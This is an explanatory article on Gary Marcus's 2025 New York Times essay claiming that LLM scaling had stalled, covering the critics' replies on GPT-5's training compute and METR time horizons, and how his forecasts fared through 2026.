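# Gary Marcus's 2025 essay "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking"

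## What the essay argues

*The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* (2025) is a guest essay by the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which The New York Times published on 3 September 2025 and also ran under the headline "How to Rethink A.I." Marcus argued that AI companies had staked too much on the single idea that ever larger models would lead to human-level intelligence, and that the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks earlier had exposed the mistake. He urged governments and investors to fund other kinds of research and called for new laws on the harms of AI.

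The models the essay discusses are large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to write and answer questions. Marcus uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI as smart and flexible as any human expert. Other writers define AGI differently. Semafor described it, in a report on the GPT-5 launch, as the point when models perform at or above human level in all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses humans.

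### Marcus and the "wall"

Marcus is professor emeritus of psychology and neural science at New York University, and he founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016. His doubts about neural networks long predate LLMs. In *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview with Hoffmann, he described an experiment from the 1990s in which he trained small networks to output the same number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled some new even numbers correctly but failed systematically on odd ones. He concluded that such networks interpolate well between training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them, a problem that researchers now call distribution shift.

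He turned this into an argument about the AI industry in March 2022, in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay for the magazine Nautilus. The essay made two objections to the plan of just building bigger models. First, bigger models had become better at predicting words, which Marcus did not accept as a measure of comprehension. Second, the "scaling laws" behind the plan were observations, not physical laws like gravity, and might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He wanted to combine neural networks with older, rule-based AI.

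The reception was hostile. Marcus quoted some of it three years later in a commentary for Fortune, *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, had joked that cars with AI-powered driving assistance were not hitting walls either. "The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking" is partly a reply to these critics, and in it Marcus says he now seems to have been right.

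### What people expected of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman said on the launch livestream that GPT-3 had been like talking to a high school student, GPT-4o perhaps a college student, and GPT-5 a PhD-level expert in any subject. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reported strong results. The model scored 94.6% on a 2025 mathematics competition without tools and 74.9% on a test of real software repairs. With web search on, its answers were about 45% less likely to contain a factual error than GPT-4o's.

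GPT-5 was a bundle of models, including a fast one and a reasoning model, which is trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. A router chose between them for each question, and on the first day it broke. According to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025), users posted simple mistakes in maths and geography and complained that they could no longer choose older models. Altman admitted that the fault had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and OpenAI brought the older models back. Some of the errors that circulated that week therefore came from the weaker model answering questions meant for the reasoning model. Axios also noted that GPT-5 was at its best in coding, which does not produce examples that go viral.

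Marcus writes that Altman "implied" GPT-5 could be tantamount to AGI. This is only partly fair. At the press briefing before the launch, Altman called the model "generally intelligent" but, as Windows Central reported, added that by most people's definition of AGI it still lacked something important, such as the ability to keep learning after release. But Altman had also written in January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, as Marcus pointed out in *GPT-5* (2025), a newsletter post published two days after the launch, and many people did expect a very large step.

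### Scaling and scaling laws

Scaling means improving models by training them with more data, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and computing power. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size, training data or training compute.

The best-known early example comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. At OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University, they trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured how badly each one predicted text it had not seen. Their measure, called the loss, is higher when the model gives less probability to the word that in fact comes next. For training compute C, spent as efficiently as possible, they found

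L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C₀ is a constant. The exponent is very small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a fall of about 11%. A hundred times the compute multiplies it by 0.79, a fall of about 21%. To halve the loss takes about a million times the compute.

These numbers are now out of date. In 2022 DeepMind's "Chinchilla" law replaced the Kaplan law as the guide to spending a training budget, and it calls for more text per parameter. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that this change cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on the size of the model. Textbook versions of the law also include a minimum error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the formula as L = L∞ + A·C^−α, where L∞ is the error that no amount of compute removes and A·C^−α is the part that shrinks as compute grows. Kaplan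 and colleagues had expected a limit like this, since nobody can predict human language perfectly. They also estimated that their own equations would start to contradict each other at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

Neither Marcus nor his opponents can win the argument with a scaling law alone, partly because diminishing returns are built into it, as Kaplan and colleagues say outright. The formula predicts a modest gain from a hundredfold increase, so such a gain does not show that the formula has failed. It is equally odd to deny the diminishing returns. After the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said there was no reason to believe in any diminishing return on pre-training. He also said that "our scaling laws still hold", which, taken literally, contradicts that claim.

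The other reason is that prediction error is not the same as ability. A 21% fall in loss might produce a slightly more fluent model or one that can suddenly do arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues wanted someone to check whether lower loss meant better performance on real language tasks, and suggested that smooth loss curves could hide jumps in capability. Marcus's 2022 complaint about comprehension rests on the same distinction, though he expected smaller gains in ability.

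The Kaplan law describes pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. It has no term for post-training, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, but by 2025 companies were putting much more effort into that stage. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training rewards successful attempts.

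### The case that scaling has "lost steam"

Marcus argues against the belief that ever more data and hardware would eventually lead to AGI or even superintelligence, which he calls "speculative and unproven". He grants that scaling worked for a while, and that earlier GPT models improved impressively on their predecessors. GPT-4, the last of the improvements he credits, came a year after his essay about the wall. He then says that this success began to run out, and gives three examples.

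The first example is GPT-5. Within hours of its release, critics found that it failed some simple maths questions, could not count reliably and gave absurd answers to old riddles. It still hallucinated, stating false things as if they were true. In his August newsletter post, Marcus adds that it still broke the rules of chess and failed badly when he tried it on images. His better point is that GPT-5 failed "in all the same qualitative ways as its predecessors", after years of growth in everything the companies knew how to grow. The errors alone prove little, because every model makes some. Marcus's critics answered that GPT-5 was not a larger model, which matters a good deal for an argument about size.

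The second example is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Marcus says that it had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 and was only moderately better. The figure comes from Musk. *xAI releases Grok 4, claiming Ph.D.-level smarts across all fields* (Buntz, 2025) reports that he described a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another from Grok 3 to Grok 4. But according to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company scaled up pre-training for Grok 3 and reinforcement learning for Grok 4. It ran the reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", which suggests that total training compute roughly doubled from Grok 3 to Grok 4, if both started from the same pre-trained model. The total increase over Grok 2 may therefore be well short of 100 times.

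"Moderately better" is hard to check because Marcus gives no measure. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, against about 8.6% for the previous best closed model. In August, Marcus used Grok 4's lead on that test as evidence against GPT-5. A month later, the essay somewhat awkwardly presents the same model as a failure of scaling.

His third example is Meta's Llama 4, which he describes as a "jumbo-size" model, much larger than its predecessor, that most people viewed as a failure. He does not say which Llama 4 he means. Meta had released Maverick, with 400 billion parameters, and was holding back Behemoth, with 2 trillion, according to *Meta releases Llama 4 models, claiming superior performance*. The word "jumbo" fits Behemoth best. The public could not judge that model before the essay appeared, but what was known about it supports Marcus's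 argument. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, wrote that Meta delayed the model after engineers struggled to improve it substantially.

In its strongest form, the essay's argument is that three rich companies with separate staff each made a large new investment in the same basic recipe and got less than they had promised. Their models still made the old kinds of error. Bad luck or bad management might explain one disappointment, but three in a few months suggest that the recipe is at fault. The essay concludes that scaling is yielding smaller gains, and since the people who expected AGI by 2027 were relying on scaling, the chances of its arrival by then "now seem remote".

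The last step is the weakest, because it follows only if the companies had nothing else to rely on, and by then they had reasoning models. Marcus does not discuss these in the September essay, but he had in February. He accepted then that letting a model compute for longer before answering was "the next big thing" and would help on some problems, but he expected the help to stay mostly within mathematics and coding. In these verifiable domains, a computer can check answers automatically, so companies can generate unlimited correct examples to train on. They can't do this for open-ended problems in the real world. Much of the disagreement between Marcus and his critics is about whether skill learned in verifiable domains carries over to other problems.

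### The diagnosis and the remedies

Marcus calls LLMs "souped-up statistical regurgitation machines" and says that even very large ones do not fully understand the concepts they are exposed to. He draws on psychology, child development, philosophy of mind and linguistics to trace this to three gaps, and suggests a research idea for each.

1. **World models.** A world model is an internal representation of things, their relations and how they behave, which a system can consult and update. Someone reading a novel keeps track of who the characters are, what they want and how they are related. LLMs, Marcus says, fail to extract proper models of this kind from their training data, which is why they make illegal chess moves however many games they have trained on. He wants research to centre on systems that have them.
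2. **Built-in knowledge.** Machine-learning researchers like their systems to learn everything from scratch. Marcus, with the psychologists Steven Pinker and Elizabeth Spelke, holds that humans are born with some core knowledge. He suggests building in basic concepts such as time, space and causality, so that a system can organise what it learns afterwards.
3. **More than one mechanism.** The psychologist Daniel Kahneman described one system of human thought that is fast and automatic, and another that is slow and deliberate. Marcus likens LLMs to the fast one and complains that companies use them for every task. He would add symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rules, as logic, algebra and ordinary programs do. Systems that combine it with neural networks are called neurosymbolic AI.

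People disagree about how far a system must combine neural networks with symbolic methods to count as "neurosymbolic". Most commercial LLMs now run inside a harness, software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Because ordinary software like this is symbolic, nearly every AI product qualifies under a loose definition, while a strict one requires the symbolic part to do some of the reasoning.

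Marcus also calls for legislation. He says that the government has let AI companies "lead a charmed life with almost zero regulation", and that it should now address harms the companies have pushed onto the public. He lists misinformation, deepfakes, low-quality "AI slop", cybercrime, copyright infringement, mental health and energy use. He connects this to the rest of the essay by saying that inflated expectations had shaped government policy. But the call for legislation doesn't depend on his view of scaling, because a reader who believes that scaling works could support all of these laws and might even want them sooner.

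### What Marcus concedes

The essay is milder than its headline. Marcus calls GPT-5 "a step forward", says it hallucinates less often than earlier models, and admits it impressed some people. He accepts that LLMs are useful, especially for coding, writing and brainstorming, where humans remain directly involved. In the August post, he had called GPT-5 "not a terrible model" and reported that it got several of his first questions right.

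Marcus wants "a shot at AGI" and thinks new ideas are the way to get one, so he is not saying that AGI is impossible. In February he allowed that scaling "may be part of the solution". He rejects pure scaling, the view that size alone will be enough. That rejection is much easier to defend than the claim that scaling has lost steam, and the essay moves between the two without distinguishing them. Evidence that bigger models still improve would weaken the second claim but not the first.

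### Facts, forecasts and recommendations

Marcus makes reports, forecasts and recommendations, and each needs a different kind of test. The reports describe what had already happened by September 2025. Most of the forecasts are loose, because he gives no probabilities and dates only two of them. The recommendations can be wise or unwise whether or not the forecasts come true. The claim that "scaling has lost steam" is worded as a report, but it matters to investors only as a forecast, so it counts as both.

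| Kind | Claim | What a test has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | GPT-5 was a step forward but no great leap | How far it improved on earlier models, and whether it was a scaled-up model at all |
| Fact | Grok 4 and Llama 4 brought little for their size | What "training" and "size" refer to, and which measure of progress to use |
| Forecast | AGI by 2027 is a remote prospect | Whether any system is as smart and as flexible as any human expert |
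| Forecast | LLMs will keep stumbling over truth, hallucinations and reasoning | How often, since Marcus names no error rate that would prove him wrong |
| Forecast | Neurosymbolic AI "may well eclipse pure scaling" by the end of the decade | Which systems count as neurosymbolic, and whether anyone still practises pure scaling |
| Recommendation | Fund research outside scaling, above all on his three ideas | Whether funders did so, and what came of it |
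| Recommendation | Legislate on the costs and harms that fall on the public | Which laws governments passed, and which harms they cover |

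## The critics' case: GPT-5 was on trend and was not a larger model

The essay drew quick and mostly hostile replies from people who follow AI closely. The longest, published six days after the essay, was *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), which answered it claim by claim. Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was only an incremental improvement on o3, the company's previous reasoning model. But he worried that readers of the Times, many of them in government, would conclude that progress had stalled and AGI was a distant concern.

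### GPT-5 was not a scaled-up model

The journalist Shakeel Hashim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, criticized Marcus for writing that GPT-5 "shows decisively that scaling has lost steam" without telling readers that OpenAI had not scaled the model up. GPT-5's results therefore can't show what a larger model would do.

Marcus called this "intellectually dishonest". He said he had been comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and that GPT-5 was surely larger. He first claimed it was at least as big as GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI had released in February 2025, then said only that the two might be the same size. He also argued that if OpenAI really had decided not to scale, after all its publicity, the company must know that scaling had reached diminishing returns and that it was time to rely on symbolic tools. When another user pointed out that GPT-4.5 had been very expensive to run, Marcus asked what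 it meant that a company valued at $300 billion could no longer afford to scale.

OpenAI has not published GPT-5's size. The most detailed estimate is in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published on 26 September 2025 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. It estimates the compute used in the final training run, not the number of parameters. Each earlier whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 broke this pattern and very likely used less than GPT-4.5.

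Epoch's explanation is that adding post-training compute had become more efficient than adding pre-training compute. Developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024 they found techniques for reasoning models that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. Epoch gives an example with round numbers. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the new techniques would give the same overall performance for $20 million and $2 million, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. Epoch describes the saving as a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark. These figures also exclude experiments, and with those included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

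On this evidence, Hashim was right that GPT-5 did not test what a much larger model could do. Marcus may be right that it used more compute than GPT-4, but it probably didn't use much more. Epoch says most leading models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its total compute. Under the exponent in the old Kaplan law, tripling compute lowers prediction error by about 5%, compared with 21% for the hundredfold increase that used to come with each new GPT number.

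Marcus's fallback position holds up somewhat better. OpenAI got more for its money from post-training than it would have from further pre-training. Mowshowitz comes close to conceding this when he says that making models bigger had "lost steam" relative to other methods because of the cost, though he thought this was old news. But further pre-training still offered some return, and money was not the only constraint. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's analyst Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Another hundredfold scale-up would have tied up around half of them for three months, while the company also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI's choice also gives little support to Marcus's remark about symbolic tools, because post-training still trains a neural network.

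GPT-4.5, which the essay doesn't mention, would have been a better example for Marcus because it was a bigger model. Epoch thinks it was probably an attempt at GPT-5. You believes that OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet and saw this as "a big disaster". In a newsletter post on the GPT-5 launch, the forecaster Peter Wildeford defended GPT-4.5 by saying that it was not a reasoning model and so was not meant to beat models that were. That doesn't explain the loss to Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model either. Wildeford was unsure about pre-training. He suspected that OpenAI had built GPT-5 on something smaller than GPT-4.5, and said that if it had done so because the larger model didn't help, this would strongly suggest that pre-training was no longer worthwhile.

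### Progress was on trend

Mowshowitz argues more broadly that AI improved about as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, whether or not the improvement came from larger models. The best evidence for this is the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

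p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the value of t at which its chance of success is one half. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can work, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

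Epoch AI used these figures to compare model generations. GPT-4's horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was 25 times GPT-4's. The second jump was smaller but took less time, about 29 months compared with 33. Both amount to a doubling roughly every six months. Wildeford's model had predicted a horizon of 2.9 hours for GPT-5, with a 90% range of 1.4 to 4.4 hours, and METR's result fell well within that range.

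Epoch also suggested why such a large improvement felt small. OpenAI's main release between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was GPT-3.5, but between GPT-4 and GPT-5 it released GPT-4o, o1 and o3, and Anthropic and Google were plausibly ahead at times. By August 2025 many users were comparing GPT-5 with models that were a few months old. A commentator who posts as Prinz complained that people were treating OpenAI's choice of name as evidence about AI. The company could have called o3 "GPT-5" four months earlier, or waited about four months and given the name to the model that had just won gold at the international mathematics and informatics olympiads.

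In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the horizons with a larger set of tasks, and the comparison changed a good deal.

| | Original estimate | January 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 | about 25 times | about 61 times |
| GPT-5 relative to o3 | about 1.5 times | about 1.8 times |

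The revision favours the critics, but a ratio that can move from 25 to 61 is imprecise. METR's range for GPT-5 alone runs from 117 to 480 minutes. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and named the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. *How to game the METR plot* makes the harsher complaint that people were drawing big conclusions about AGI from just 14 tasks. It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but still got a horizon of 59 minutes because it failed every task lasting two to four hours.

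The other half of Epoch's comparison uses scores on well-known benchmarks. Epoch acknowledges that no single objective measure of long-term progress exists and calls the exercise "difficult and subjective". It had to use different tests for each generation because newer models get nearly full marks on most tests that GPT-3 could do at all. It also favoured tests on which the older model had struggled, which makes a large jump likely in both cases.

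Marcus distrusts this whole class of evidence. In August, his *OpenAI's Waterloo?* cited a METR study which found that LLMs did much better on coding benchmarks than in real work. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he later wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, argued that people often confuse high benchmark scores, which companies can game, with real-world flexibility. This is a serious reply to the time-horizon trend, because METR's tasks come almost entirely from verifiable domains, where Marcus already expected reasoning models to improve. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), estimated that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Wildeford noticed that GPT-5's prose tended to get worse when it thought for longer.

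METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, though the horizons differed between them. This counts against Marcus's expectation that the gains would stay mostly within mathematics and coding, although these results also come from benchmarks. Even within mathematics, progress was faster than forecasters expected. In a 2022 survey, superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

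The trend is strong evidence against the impression that AI as a whole had slowed. It does not show that Marcus was wrong about scaling in the narrow sense, because the companies had stayed on trend partly by switching methods.

### Counting and riddles

Mowshowitz objects most sharply to the line that GPT-5 "couldn't count reliably". He says the claim rests on one example built to trip the model, and that GPT-5 counts perfectly well in ordinary use. He makes the same complaint about the "old riddles". GPT-5 answers real old riddles correctly, and goes wrong on new ones written to look like a famous riddle but have a different answer. The mathematician Daniel Litt accepted that GPT-5 could give poor answers to basic maths questions, but thought the passage was "likely to mislead readers". Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said it "just isn't true" that AI can't do maths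 or count. Marcus had not gone quite that far, since he included the word "reliably".

A screenshot of GPT-5 miscounting shows only that a determined tester can make it miscount, not that it miscounts in everyday use or that it cannot count. To judge those broader claims, a reader would need to know, as Mowshowitz asks, whether the question was typical or a trick, and whether the tester got the error at once or went looking for it.

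Trick questions are good evidence for Marcus's view that LLMs lack world models. A system that gives the famous answer to an altered riddle has probably matched the wording without working out the situation, and Marcus's 1990s experiment with odd numbers used similar logic. But he also says that LLMs have never been "worthy of our trust", and to support that he needs errors from everyday use and some idea of how common they are, which the essay doesn't give. He does not need to claim that GPT-5 cannot count at all, though plenty of Times readers must have thought he meant that.

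Marcus had already had this argument in 2022 with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander pointed out that most of the GPT errors on Marcus's lists had quickly disappeared in newer models. Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer to any given question had probably gone up, but said the underlying problem remained. This reply is flawed because no number of corrected examples could refute it.

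Whole categories of task make a better test than single examples. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests counting with visual questions, such as how many tangled loops a picture contains. On five such tasks, OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5 got 3 of 25 questions right, while three people averaged nearly 24. That comes much closer to showing that a model cannot count than anything in the essay does, at least for complicated pictures.

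### How soon is "imminent"?

Marcus wrote on Twitter that anyone who thought AGI was impossible was wrong, and that anyone who thought it was imminent was "just as wrong". Wildeford asked about someone who expected it in 4 to 15 years. Marcus answered, "8-15 and we might reach an agreement." He called four years "awfully unlikely" because too many core cognitive problems were not getting attention, and solutions would take time to roll out even after someone had the basic insights.

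Mowshowitz called this a "highly reasonable" position but thought it contradicted the headline. He took it to imply a median of about 2036. His own loosely held guess was 2031, and Wildeford's was 2033. Mowshowitz argued that if AGI is likely within 8 to 15 years, it may be the most important thing happening in the world, and governments should be preparing for it aggressively. He doubted that anyone would learn from the essay that Marcus thought AGI might be only about ten years away. Marcus had written in August that AGI would come, "maybe in the next decade". In December he told a conference that LLMs would probably never bring the promised revolution but that AGI could, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025).

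A five-year gap between medians may not matter much. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says moving the median from 6 years to 15 makes little difference to what people should do. He thinks the chance of something drastic within three years matters more, and that strategy should change substantially if the probability of AI fully automating AI research in that time went from 20% to 50%. By this standard, the essay's most useful forecast is its nearest one, that AGI "by 2027" now seems remote.

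In ordinary English, "by 2027" can mean before 2027 begins or before it ends. Mowshowitz reads it the first way, which left 16 months, and accuses Marcus of quietly moving the goalposts. The people Marcus was mocking had mostly talked about 2027 itself or later. *AI 2027*, for example, came from forecasters whose median was 2028. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Mowshowitz's post, asked three chatbots, and all three interpreted the phrase as meaning by the end of 2027, which was 28 months away.

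The choice makes little difference to the dispute. Mowshowitz thought AGI in 2026 was close to impossible and said he would offer large odds against 2027. The main disagreement was with Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark had said on 31 August that "powerful AI" was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026.

### Those who agreed

The computer scientist Cal Newport had already made much of the case that Marcus makes, in a New Yorker article in August. Newport summarises the article in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, saying that companies kept enlarging their models after GPT-4, saw diminishing returns and turned to post-training, which is close to Epoch's account. He compares pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and expects post-training to bring better products but no more great leaps. He and Epoch therefore disagree mainly about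 how much post-training can achieve. Marcus told Newport that few companies were finding the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024, regardless of benchmark scores.

Others accepted the critics' facts about progress but still doubted that LLMs would lead to AGI. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Mowshowitz's post, called rapid progress "indisputable", but after months of using o3 for mathematical research and Claude Opus 4.1 for coding, he was more certain than ever that LLMs would not scale to AGI. He compared the industry to Cyc, a project that took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million to enter expert knowledge by hand, in the hope that general intelligence would emerge. AI companies now pay experts to write questions and worked answers for training, and Ruthenis thought that this, too, produced an ever larger collection of special cases. He still gave LLMs about a 20%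 chance of becoming transformative or catastrophic, and thought that policy should be much the same whether or not they counted as real general intelligence.

White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz could find no reason for this claim except GPT-5, and replied that it was defensible only if "imminent" meant within about a year. David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, had already said in August that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025) and had described the current situation as "Goldilocks". Marcus agreed with Krishnan and Sacks that AGI was not imminent, but he wanted more regulation of AI companies.

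## How the essay's forecasts have fared

In September 2025 Marcus and his critics were arguing mainly about one model. By December 2026 many more had come out, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and several new generations of Anthropic's Claude.

### Training compute since GPT-5

Epoch AI predicted that the flagship models of 2026 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. This has probably happened, but the evidence is indirect. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credited "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which suggests that it had gone back to spending heavily on pre-training. Before the launch, a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, repeated a leaker's claim that the model had 10 trillion parameters, more than five times the unofficial estimate for GPT-4. Even if this rumour is true,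 parameter count alone doesn't determine training compute, which also depends on the amount of training data.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October that its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from AI doing its own research. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. This is some evidence against the claim that the gains from scaling have slowed. But compute and investment increased together, so their effects are hard to separate, and the extra compute may have gone into more reinforcement learning rather than a larger model.

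Marcus thinks events have proved him right. In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, written after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025, he said the field was starting to agree with his earlier claim that scaling alone would never produce general intelligence. He also repeated his 2022 remark that scaling "may well be better than anything else we currently have". Gains from extra compute are evidence against only the essay's stronger claim that scaling had lost steam.

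### Time horizons since GPT-5

METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time, kept growing after GPT-5.

| Model | Date of figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes, later revised to 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
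| Claude Mythos | May 2026 | about 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

METR's latest report is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the report's doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The table is consistent with this. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about elevenfold from GPT-5's revised figure in the 13 months between the two launches, which means it doubled every 3.7 months. Across the earlier GPT generations, it doubled about every six months.

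This was faster than even some well-informed people expected. Cotra (2026) forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative, as she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

The exact horizons are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's estimates of how long people take to complete the tasks are systematically wrong.

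Using 228 tasks and 26 AIs, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Because it doesn't, extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was between 2 and 30 minutes and GPT-5's was longer, so the critics' comparison of the two made GPT-5 look better than it should have. The gains since GPT-5 are all above 30 minutes, so they aren't inflated in this way.

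Marcus objects to what people infer from the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026 after the Mythos result, he pointed out that 50% success is a low bar when the main problem with these systems is reliability. At 80% success, GPT-5's horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Fitting METR's formula to the model's 50% and 80% horizons gives about four minutes at 95% success and half a minute at 99%. These are extrapolations well beyond what METR measured, but they show why "a week's work" doesn't mean work that an employer could safely leave to the model.

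However, the low bar is weak evidence about the speed of progress. Marcus says that METR's 80% graph has the same general shape. He responds to the trend by arguing that babies also double in weight for a while, and that AI may run into limits on energy, chips or what formal checking can do for informal problems. None of these limits had visibly slowed the curve by November.

He also thought that much of the recent gain came from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and harnesses, rather than scaling. METR tests the model and its tools together, so its graph can't show whether he is right. If he is, the trend is still good evidence that AI is improving, but poor evidence that scaling is the reason.

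Marcus's claims about which tasks have improved have held up better. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers. METR's November report included tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam calculated that at 80% success the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

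### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus's second forecast was that LLMs would continue to struggle with truth, hallucinations and reasoning. The most impressive evidence against it came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and by 2026 it was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that under the hypothesis all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line, which gives the tightest possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

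*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Mathematicians already had a proof, by Stepanov, of a similar statement about function fields, which behave in many ways like the whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at one point, and a counterpart is hard to find among the whole numbers. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided the work to the right place to apply them. Claude did much of the work that followed. The proof imitates multiplicity with a long chain of steps called theta lifts, and Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum over the primes and their powers up to X. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline covers just six weeks, from an OpenAI result on 6 October to the finished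 proof on 16 November.

The two of them released the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof. The code builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean. Within a day, the maintainers of these tools had checked the proof in four ways, which they describe in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

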